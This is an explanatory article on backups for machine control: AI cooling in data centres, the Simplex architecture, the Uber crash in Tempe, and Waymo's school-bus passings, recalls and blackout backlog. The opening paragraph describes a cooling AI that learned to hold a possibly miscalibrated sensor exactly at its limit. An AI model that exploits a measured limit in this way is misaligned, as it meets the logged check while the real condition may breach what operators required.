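Sensors drifted as well. In one case, the 45°F limit applied to a sensor in the shared supply pipe, while the sensor inside a chiller read two degrees higher. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the pipe's reading to exactly 45°F. If the pipe's sensor was accurate, this saved energy within the limit. If that sensor was reading low, the water would have been warmer than the limit allowed, even though the logged temperature was still 45°F.

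### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is a general design for using a controller that engineers cannot fully trust. As *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it, an advanced controller normally runs the plant, a simpler baseline controller stands by, and a decision module switches between them. Engineers certify the baseline controller and the switch in advance, so the plant stays safe even if the advanced controller has bugs. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the design to a driving instructor's car, with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The car stays safe even if the learner drives badly, provided that the instructor is good and takes over soon enough.

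Google's system has the same general design, with conventional rules as the backup that can take over, but Gamble and Gao offer no formal proof that the backup is safe. Researchers disagree about how much proof a backup needs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one approach that requires extensive verification of the backup and the switch, and another that assumes nothing about the backup. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) take the second approach in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. They replace the advance proof with checks while the system runs, and they prove that the resulting design is safe. In one of their case studies, it prevents collisions among F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks flying them sometimes issue unsafe commands.

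A separate backup can also protect against attackers. *S3A* (2012) puts the backup and the switch on their own hardware, so that malicious software in the main controller cannot reach them. The design is meant to counter attacks like Stuxnet, a computer worm that reprogrammed industrial controllers.

The protection covers only dangers that someone has defined as a limit on something the system measures. A Simplex switch on the industrial estate's gates would have monitored only their motors and locks, so it would have allowed them to close on the evening of the flood.

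### Where the boundary must lie

The backup has to take over before the plant reaches its limit, because the plant keeps changing until the backup takes effect. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup can keep the system safe from that point on. A common rule shrinks the set of recoverable states further, by a margin equal to the fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the time between checks.

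Take an invented server room whose air must not exceed 25°C. In the worst case, with the servers busy and the AI cooling far too little, the air warms by 0.3 degrees a minute. The backup needs 3 minutes to open the valves and stop the rise, so the room is recoverable only up to 25 − 0.3 × 3 = 24.1°C. If the switch checks the temperature every 5 minutes, the air may warm by another 1.5 degrees before the switch notices, and the thermometer may read 0.2 degrees low. The boundary is therefore

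25 − 0.3 × (5 + 3) − 0.2 = 22.4°C.

If the room normally runs at 23°C, this boundary is useless because the backup would always be in control. Checking the temperature more often solves this. A local controller that reads the thermometer every 30 seconds can wait until 25 − 0.3 × (0.5 + 3) − 0.2 = 23.75°C before switching to the backup, even if the AI chooses its settings only every five minutes.

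If the automatic switch were replaced by an alarm and an operator who takes 10 minutes to arrive, understand the screen and act, the alarm would have to sound at about 20.8°C, which is more than two degrees below the room's normal temperature. The operator would hear it all day and soon ignore it. Even a competent operator is therefore a poor last line of defence in this room, and the fast automatic switch has to do that job. The operator is still useful for slower work, such as noticing that the thermometer has drifted.

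### Machine control of cooling today

Data-centre chips can now heat up faster than they could in Google's early systems, because thousands of chips working on the same AI task can go from idle to full power within seconds. Phaidra, whose chief executive, Jim Gao, co-wrote both of Google's announcements, sells AI control for the liquid that cools such chips (Phaidra, 2026). Conventional controllers respond only after the liquid warms, which delays them by three to five minutes. Phaidra's controller monitors the power supply instead, and the company reports that it responds in under ten seconds. In tests with the chipmaker NVIDIA and the data-centre operator CoreWeave, it reduced temperature overshoots by 75 to 80 per cent. CoreWeave is extending it to the rest of its liquid-cooled machines.

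Phaidra argues that steadier temperatures will let operators run the cooling water warmer and save more energy. Warmer water would reduce the margin that protects the servers when the AI fails. If the AI failed during a surge, a conventional backup might respond minutes too late, and the chips would have to slow down to avoid damage, as they already do when they get hot.

The most detailed recent trial took place in a commercial data centre in China that serves a large video-sharing site. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent in two server rooms and no breach of the 25°C limit in more than 2,000 hours. The owner let the AI run 4 cooling units in each room at first, then 6, and finally all 10 or 11. In a small test room where mistakes would do little harm, two rival learning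 methods used little energy but let the air get too warm.

Two thousand hours is less than three months. If breaches occurred at random at a steady rate, a run that long without one would still be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of about 13 a year. This result is encouraging, but the owner has to rely mostly on the limits and the backup for assurance.

Other companies use AI control too. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that the company has used AI to set airflow since 2021, cutting fan energy by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent in one pilot region. Japan's NTT Data and Daikin planned to start a trial in July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*. But most data centres still rely on conventional controllers, as Zhan and colleagues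 note, and operators have grown warier of AI. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, cite industry surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI-based decisions fell from 76 per cent in 2022 to 58 per cent in 2024. Their own system, which tests each control policy on a constantly updated simulation of the plant and has experts verify it before use, saved up to 4 per cent.

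Language models have so far had a different job in this field. *Semantic Blindness* (Singh and Levstik, 2026) explains that at Phaidra, a language model helps operators find and diagnose faults, while separate specialised agents monitor and optimise the plant.

### Why cooling suits machine control

Cooling systems have few controls for their size. A data centre may have thousands of sensors, but Luo and colleagues' controller had only 12 settings to choose, each with a fixed range that engineers could check. The goal is also easy to measure. Reducing energy use within a temperature limit is close to what owners want, so optimising for it is less likely to produce results they don't want.

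A change in water flow takes effect within about five minutes, so the controller soon receives data showing whether its prediction was right. Luo and colleagues did not let the AI control settings with slower feedback. They left the number of running chillers to fixed rules, because a chiller had to stay on or off for two hours. They also kept the AI from controlling the order in which chillers took turns, which could change only every few weeks.

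Most cooling mistakes can be undone. Too much cooling wastes electricity, and a room that gets slightly warm will cool again, so the backup can nearly always cool more than necessary. This is also why Luo and colleagues could let their controller try promising but uncertain settings 5 per cent of the time in occupied buildings. A long cooling failure is more serious because it can shut down the services that depend on the servers.

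Finally, the controller's task involves hardly any human institutions, such as customs, rights of way or unwritten agreements with neighbours. Even so, building managers struggled to put what they knew about a chiller plant into 83 limits. Power and water networks have similar pumps and valves, but the people they supply may include a patient on a home ventilator whom no sensor detects.

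## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: a human driver as backup

Google's cooling controllers had an automatic backup, while Uber's self-driving test cars relied on a person in the driver's seat. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first person killed in a collision with a self-driving test car.

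The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and software. The software did all the driving along a mapped route that Uber's cars had travelled about 50,000 times. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, was on the loop. Her job was to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and to take over in an emergency. She could take control at once by steering, braking or accelerating.

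### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and video. The table summarizes the account in the board's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

| Seconds before impact | The software's label for Herzberg | The path it predicted | The car and its operator |
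|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | None yet | None | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | The car is doing 44 mph, about 107 metres away |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | The car comes out of a curve, 74 metres away |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and the next lane | |
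| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The software registers an emergency and holds back the brakes |
| 1 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | An alert sounds |
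| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had lost some speed because it was approaching a planned right turn.

The sensors detected Herzberg early, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions, and it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It usually treated an object with no history as stationary. If the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" lasted a little longer, it predicted that the object would follow its lane. Although Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, the software did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact.

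The right label might not have been enough either. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing, although it could sometimes detect them doing so if it tracked them as pedestrians without interruption. Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to look out for such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they met them routinely. The company could have supplied this missing context to the software.

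### Why the car did not brake

Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no alert sounded when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely, not merely to make the impact less severe. By then, hard braking could not prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

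The Volvo also had its own emergency brake, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber's installation switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber explained that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and that the brake unit could not resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its braking system switched on. The car avoided her in 17, partly because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, obtained similar results on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

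After the crash, Uber resolved the conflict between its system and Volvo's by changing its radar frequency and working with Volvo to settle which system's braking commands took priority. Volvo's braking system could therefore have served as an automatic backup, like the conventional controller in Google's plants.

### How much warning was enough

A car that travels at speed *v* while its driver reacts for time *t*, and then brakes at a steady rate *a*, needs a distance of

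*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2 × *a*).

At 44 mph, or 19.7 metres per second, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² (the most that Uber's software would use) needs about 57 metres to stop, 29.5 while reacting and 27.7 while braking. At that speed a car covers 110 metres in 5.6 seconds, close to the 107 metres that the NTSB gives for the first detection. An alert at that moment would have left about 50 metres to spare. This driver could have stopped in time if the alert had come at least about 2.9 seconds before impact.

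A distracted driver may take longer to respond. About 19 minutes before the crash, Vasquez took control three seconds after an alert that the software was disengaging. With a three-second reaction time, the car needs 87 metres to stop, so an alert at first detection could still have prevented the crash.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 24 metres away, too close to stop even if braking began immediately. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the speed at impact to about 17 mph. Uber's software could not have slowed the car that much, because it also limited how quickly braking could build up and would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full force. The alert Vasquez received came when the car was less than 4 metres from Herzberg.

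If the software had alerted operators to every object beside the road, they would soon have ignored the alerts. It would have been better to alert them when the software repeatedly failed to settle on a label for an object. The cooling controller that Luo and colleagues tested acted more cautiously when its neural networks disagreed, whereas Uber's software predicted that an object it could not identify would stay where it was.

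An attentive driver would probably not have needed an alert. The NTSB accepts that such a driver might have missed Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was still in the curve. But once the road straightened, the streetlights were good enough to make her visible from 74 metres away, and the NTSB estimates that the driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start to respond.

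### The operator and the company

A camera inside the car recorded where Vasquez was looking. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. On an earlier pass along the same road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, long enough for a car doing 44 mph to cover more than 500 metres.

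Her personal phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the NTSB concluded that this phone had distracted her. Her lawyers disputed this, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). They said the show was playing on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone, so she was not watching the road in either account.

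Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both tasks to the driver, who recorded events on a tablet. This allowed the company to run more cars, but it meant that the driver sometimes had to look away from the road with no one else there to watch it.

Uber could have discovered the problem from its cameras, but its managers seldom reviewed the video. In the reviews they did between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's video before the crash. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no experience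 in safety management.

### Who was held responsible

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Arizona treated a person in the car as a safeguard. Seventeen days before the crash, the governor signed an order requiring companies that tested cars with no one on board to state in writing that the cars could reach a safe condition by themselves. Uber did not file this statement because it was not required for cars with an operator on board.

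The NTSB does not determine legal liability. That decision went first to the Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019) because local prosecutors had previously worked with Uber. The office found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part, Wamsley reports in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

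At the sentencing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving her alone in the car. Both arguments have force. Vasquez had working brakes and enough time to use them, so her control was real. But Uber gave her a job that people are known to do badly and rarely checked whether she was doing it.

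### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

Thirty-five years before the crash, Bainbridge wrote, citing experiments by Mackworth (1950), that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. An automatic alarm should therefore watch for rare faults, although somebody must then notice if the alarm fails. For failures that take only seconds, Bainbridge called for a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, Bainbridge argued, the process should not be built. Uber's design did the opposite, since the software handled gradual changes alone and left the first second of a sudden emergency to the operator.

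Later experiments measured how people come to rely on a machine. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults a simulated flight in which they steered and managed fuel by hand. An automatic system corrected faults on four gauges but missed some, which the participants had to catch. Half of them used a system whose reliability changed every ten minutes, and they were soon catching more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed. The others used a system whose reliability stayed constant, and they caught far fewer. Their results did not differ significantly whether the constant system caught 56 or 87.5 per cent of the faults, so consistent performance made people complacent even when it was poor.

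Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* that the gap became substantial after about 20 minutes, but disappeared when participants only had to watch the gauges. This finding supports Uber's original arrangement, in which the driver only had to watch the road.

Simulated driving produces a similar decline. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton asked people to watch for badly positioned cars at junctions, which the automation could not detect. A summary of the study, *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), reports that the 22 young adults detected 30 per cent fewer hazards at the end of a 40-minute drive than at the beginning, and that they found the task stressful. *Underload on the Road*, which reviews earlier vigilance research, says that most of the decline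 occurs in the first 15 minutes.

The evidence is mixed. *Mind the road*, another simulator experiment, found no overall slowing in people's responses to hazards as the drive went on, though responses did become slightly slower under partial automation than in manual driving.

Vasquez's car had been driving itself continuously for 19 minutes when it hit Herzberg, which fits these timings. But she had set up her phone before leaving the depot, so fading attention can't be the whole explanation. She had also completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, which may have taught her that she could safely look away. The laboratory results show that even an operator trying hard to pay attention would have been an unreliable backup.

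### Partly automated cars on sale

Many ordinary drivers now have a similar job. Tesla's Autopilot and Volvo's Pilot Assist are level 2 systems, so the driver must keep watching the road. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on automation had contributed to two Tesla crashes, one in Williston, Florida, in 2016 that killed the driver and one in Culver City, California, in January 2018. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) describes another crash, five days after Herzberg's death, in which a Tesla under partial automation left its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit a damaged crash barrier at about 71 mph.

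Carmakers have responded with systems that check whether the driver is paying attention, but drivers adapt to whatever the system measures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, followed 14 people new to Autopilot for a month. They drove more than 12,000 miles with it and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles, according to Abhirup Roy of Reuters. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the steering wheel, and many quickly learned when the reminders would come. The institute's president, David Harkey, says in its *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that drivers will do exactly what a system trains them to think counts as paying attention.

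In a companion study, 29 volunteers using Pilot Assist were distracted about 30 per cent of the time, close to the share of her trip that Vasquez spent looking down. Motor1's *IIHS* reports that nearly all of the 14 driver-monitoring systems the institute had rated did poorly.

Uber adopted a stricter check on drivers when it resumed testing in December 2018. A camera system tracked the driver's gaze, sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also put a second person back in the car. It limited the car's speed to 25 mph, which reduces the stopping distance in the earlier calculation from 57 metres to 26. A camera can detect that a driver is looking at a phone, but a driver who faces the road may still fail to notice a hazard. The lower speed helps in both cases.

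Courts have begun to divide the blame between drivers and manufacturers. After a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California in 2019 and killed two people, prosecutors charged its driver with vehicular manslaughter, in what NHPR describes as probably the first felony case of its kind. In another 2019 crash, a driver using Autopilot reached for a dropped phone and hit a couple beside their parked car, killing one of them. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver and one-third to Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

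## Waymo's driverless cars: school buses, a blackout and the safety record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. They completed about 1.5 million rides in California in September 2026, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Unlike Uber's test car, which had an operator who could brake at any moment, a Waymo car relies only on its own software and advice from staff who may be in another state.

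### How a driverless taxi gets its authority

Waymo's cars are at level 4 on SAE's scale of driving automation, so they do all the driving under set conditions and nobody has to be ready to take over. These conditions, called the operational design domain, can include particular streets, types of road, speeds and weather.

No federal agency has to approve the cars in advance. States decide where they may operate, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can withdraw permission for one type of road and leave the rest open. Waymo checks each new software release against its own approval guidelines and sets out in a "safety case" why the system poses no unreasonable risk. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, mostly acts once cars are on the road, when it investigates incidents and can press for a recall. For a driverless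 taxi, a recall usually means a software update.

Under SAE's standard, a level 4 car should reach a fallback state by itself, but the standard sets no minimum for how good that state must be. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that it should set one. If a car waits for help in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not stop, Smith would arguably call it level 3, because it depends on a person.

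That help is called remote assistance. A person elsewhere gives the car information or advice while the software keeps driving. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The car had been travelling at 17 mph when it braked, and the child reported minor injuries. The NTSB reports that a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

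Remote assistants are involved only when a car sends them a request for help. If the software makes a mistake without detecting any uncertainty, it sends no request, and nobody working remotely is likely to notice in time.

### Passing school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when it flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, a hinged stop sign, and must stay stopped until the signals end. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a bus that was signaling this way. NHTSA, which opened an investigation in October, said the car passed the stop arm on the bus's left side while students were on the right side. The agency thought earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

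The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six violations.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users were about to do. After that, a car would sometimes stop for a school bus, wrongly detect that it was in the bus's way, and drive on to clear the road. Nothing had broken and both rules were sensible, but the software put clearing the way for the bus ahead of staying stopped for it.

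The first known case occurred on 22 September. Engineers identified the fault in October, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. On 2 December its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and decided to file a recall anyway. Waymo said the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin district replied that it had recorded five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. It wanted Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times.

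Waymo's cars were still on the bus routes at those times in the new year. At 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo approached a school bus that was picking up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The NTSB describes the incident in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and a fourth driver passed while it waited for the reply. An assistant in Novi answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the driver behind followed.

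The car had stopped for the bus and would have obeyed the law if it had waited for the arms to fold, but the human assistant's wrong answer turned a correct stop into a violation. The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant answered wrongly, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take one to two years. Waymo's arrangement let a single wrong answer override what the car's own sensors had detected. A safer arrangement would let an assistant tell a stopped car to keep waiting, but would require stronger evidence, such as a second opinion, before the car passed something that might be a school bus.

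### Why a stop arm is harder than a red light

A map can record where a traffic light is and which lanes it governs, but a school bus can stop almost anywhere. Whether a driver must stop for the bus also depends on the road. On an undivided street like East Oltorf, drivers in both directions must stop, even if they are several lanes away. If the road has a central barrier, oncoming drivers can usually continue. The details differ between states.

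Drivers may pass most stopped buses with care, including a city bus at its stop or a school bus parked with its hazard lights on. The software has to distinguish these from a school bus that is loading children. It must then keep the car stopped for as long as the bus's signals are on, with no green light to mark when it can go.

The four drivers who passed the bus on East Oltorf Street set a bad example for any car that judges a situation partly from the traffic around it. Human drivers are also a poor source of training data if enough of them break the law.

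The greatest difficulty may be that the law is meant to make drivers wait for a child who has not appeared yet and may be hidden behind the bus. Waymo's recall notice points out that the cars' sensors for detecting and avoiding people worked throughout. That offers some reassurance, but when a car detects no one on the road, only the rule requires it to stay stopped.

### The query of November 2026

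On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier recall solved the problem. NHTSA found that most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished its update. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

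NHTSA's finding shows that the passings continued after the update, but the update may still have made them less frequent. About eight weeks separate the first known case from the end of the update, and nearly a year separates the update from the query. If the rate had fallen by 70 per cent, from ten passings a week to three, there would still have been more passings after the update (105 over 35 school weeks) than before it (80 over eight weeks). Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures because NHTSA has kept the total confidential.

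Waymo's reply is also incomplete. A car that passes a school bus illegally gets a citation only if somebody records it, and the schools were closed for much of the summer. Still, several months of term without a citation would be a real improvement on the autumn of 2025, when Waymo knew of 12 citations in about seven weeks.

The recall could not have prevented every later case. It corrected how the software ranked two rules, but the passing on 12 January followed a person's wrong answer.

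### When the fallback does the harm

A driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was in a far worse incident in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her underneath. The dragging probably injured her further, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Cruise ended its driverless operations that month, and NHTSA later took action against it for failing to report the crash fully.

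Pulling over is normally the right thing to do after a collision, because a car stopped in a lane endangers everyone behind it. It was disastrous here because the software did not detect the person under the car, whom any bystander could have seen. Google's cooling plants had an easier fallback, since switching to conventional control with plenty of cold water is safe in nearly any state of the plant. No single manoeuvre is always safe for a car, so its fallback depends on the same perception that may already have failed.

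### Closed lanes and police officers

Waymo issued two more recalls in November 2026, both concerning situations in which people temporarily change the rules of the road. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One followed eleven incidents in which Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes, eight between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November. In a separate incident, police were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock when a Waymo car tried to overtake them and drove briefly onto the hard shoulder. The other recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled to them by hand.

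Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. California's DMV still called the company's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because there were workers and equipment in the construction zones. It banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then withdrew from freeways nationwide.

Waymo corrected the hand-signal fault with a software update before it filed the recall. It had no such update ready for the closed lanes, so it removed freeways from the operational design domain. This restriction works whether or not the software can recognise a closed lane, but passengers lose a faster journey. It is possible only because freeways can be separated from other roads. Waymo could not avoid school buses in the same way, except by keeping its cars off the roads near schools at certain hours, as the Austin district had asked.

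### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025 a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, affecting 130,000 customers at one point, Fortune (2025) reports. People filmed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Traffic lights were out at major junctions and police directed traffic. The city advised residents to stay at home.

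Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars are designed to treat a dead traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service in the area, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

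The company had introduced the confirmation checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. They failed when most of the cars in a large area met the same problem within minutes.

Before Waymo gave this account, Smith suggested several possible causes. The power failure might have disrupted the mobile networks that carried the requests. The cars might have rejected everything the assistants proposed. Or Waymo might have had more requests than its staff could handle and no good way to sort and assign them, which can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. The backlog Waymo described best fits this last explanation. Smith also noticed that some of the stopped taxis were blocking others. An assistant who clears cars in the order their requests arrived may release one that is still blocked by another, so somebody has to manage the fleet as a whole.

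### How a queue of cars builds up

Simple arithmetic shows how quickly such a backlog can form. Suppose a city has 800 driverless taxis, and in a blackout each one sends 12 requests for help per hour of driving and waits for an answer each time. Twenty staff who take 30 seconds per answer can handle 2,400 requests an hour.

With all 800 cars moving, 9,600 requests an hour would come in, four times what the staff can answer. The queue doesn't grow forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. If *W* cars are waiting, 800 − *W* are driving, and the queue settles when new requests arrive as fast as the staff answer them:

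12 × (800 − *W*) = 2,400, so *W* = 600.

Only 200 cars are then moving. With 600 in the queue and 2,400 answers an hour, each car waits 600 / 2,400 = 0.25 hours, or 15 minutes, after every five minutes of driving. About 520 cars are waiting within ten minutes of the blackout, so managers have little time to call in more staff.

On an ordinary day, each of the same cars might ask for help once every two hours of driving. Together they would make 400 requests an hour, which would keep the 20 assistants busy for a sixth of their time, and a car would hardly wait. A manager who looked at months of such days could reasonably conclude that the company employed too many assistants.

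Doubling the staff in the blackout would still leave 400 cars waiting for five minutes each. To remove the backlog, the company would need 80 assistants, 24 times as many as an ordinary day's requests would keep busy. Reducing the requests would work better. The original 20 assistants could keep up if each car sent fewer than three requests an hour. The company could also have each car pull over, where there is room, before it sends a request. That wouldn't shorten the wait, but it would keep the road clear for ambulances.

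Waymo chose to reduce the requests and announced an update that tells its cars when an area has lost power, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". The change transfers authority from the assistants to the software. More than 7,000 crossings in one day are some evidence that the software can be trusted with it, although assistants had confirmed an unknown share of them. Waiting for human approval had also become a risk, since a taxi stopped for 15 minutes may block a fire engine. But the update deals only with power cuts, and an earthquake or a large evacuation could cause a surge of different requests. Smith, with the legal scholar Matt Wansley, has called for emergency plans that assume overwhelmed assistants and lost communications.

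### The crash record

Waymo's crash rates are the strongest evidence against keeping a human driver in charge. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 instead of about 58. It also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused any injury, a difference of 841 crashes. The next table breaks down some of the injury crashes by type.

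| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes. Careful driving can keep a car from hitting the vehicle in front, but it does less to prevent another driver from hitting the car from behind.

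Waymo took the figures for its own cars from the crash reports that NHTSA requires driverless-car companies to file, and the figures for human drivers from police records. People don't report every crash, so Waymo raised the human rate for injury crashes, using a federal estimate that 32 per cent of them go unreported to the police. It excluded freeways and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counted every injury crash its cars were in, whoever was at fault. It could not adjust for the time of day. The methods have passed peer review, and the raw data are public.

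Teoh and colleagues, who work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, checked the record in a different way, without estimating how many human crashes go unreported. They read the descriptions of 977 incidents involving several companies' driverless cars between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They judged that someone would have done so for 64 crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, close to the company's own figure.

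Waymo's overall crash rate was lower than the human rate by 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. It was 3 per cent higher in Austin, but that figure is based on two crashes. The San Francisco comparison is also rough, because the human figures cover Oakland and other surrounding towns where Waymo did not drive. Across all the cities, Waymo's cars were in three crashes with cyclists, too few to show whether they did better or worse than human drivers.

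Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no better. The effect may persist, since nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California were driven without a passenger, according to Hubbard. But it cannot explain most of the difference, because Waymo's rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed, which does not depend on whether anyone is on board, was also 82 per cent below the human rate.

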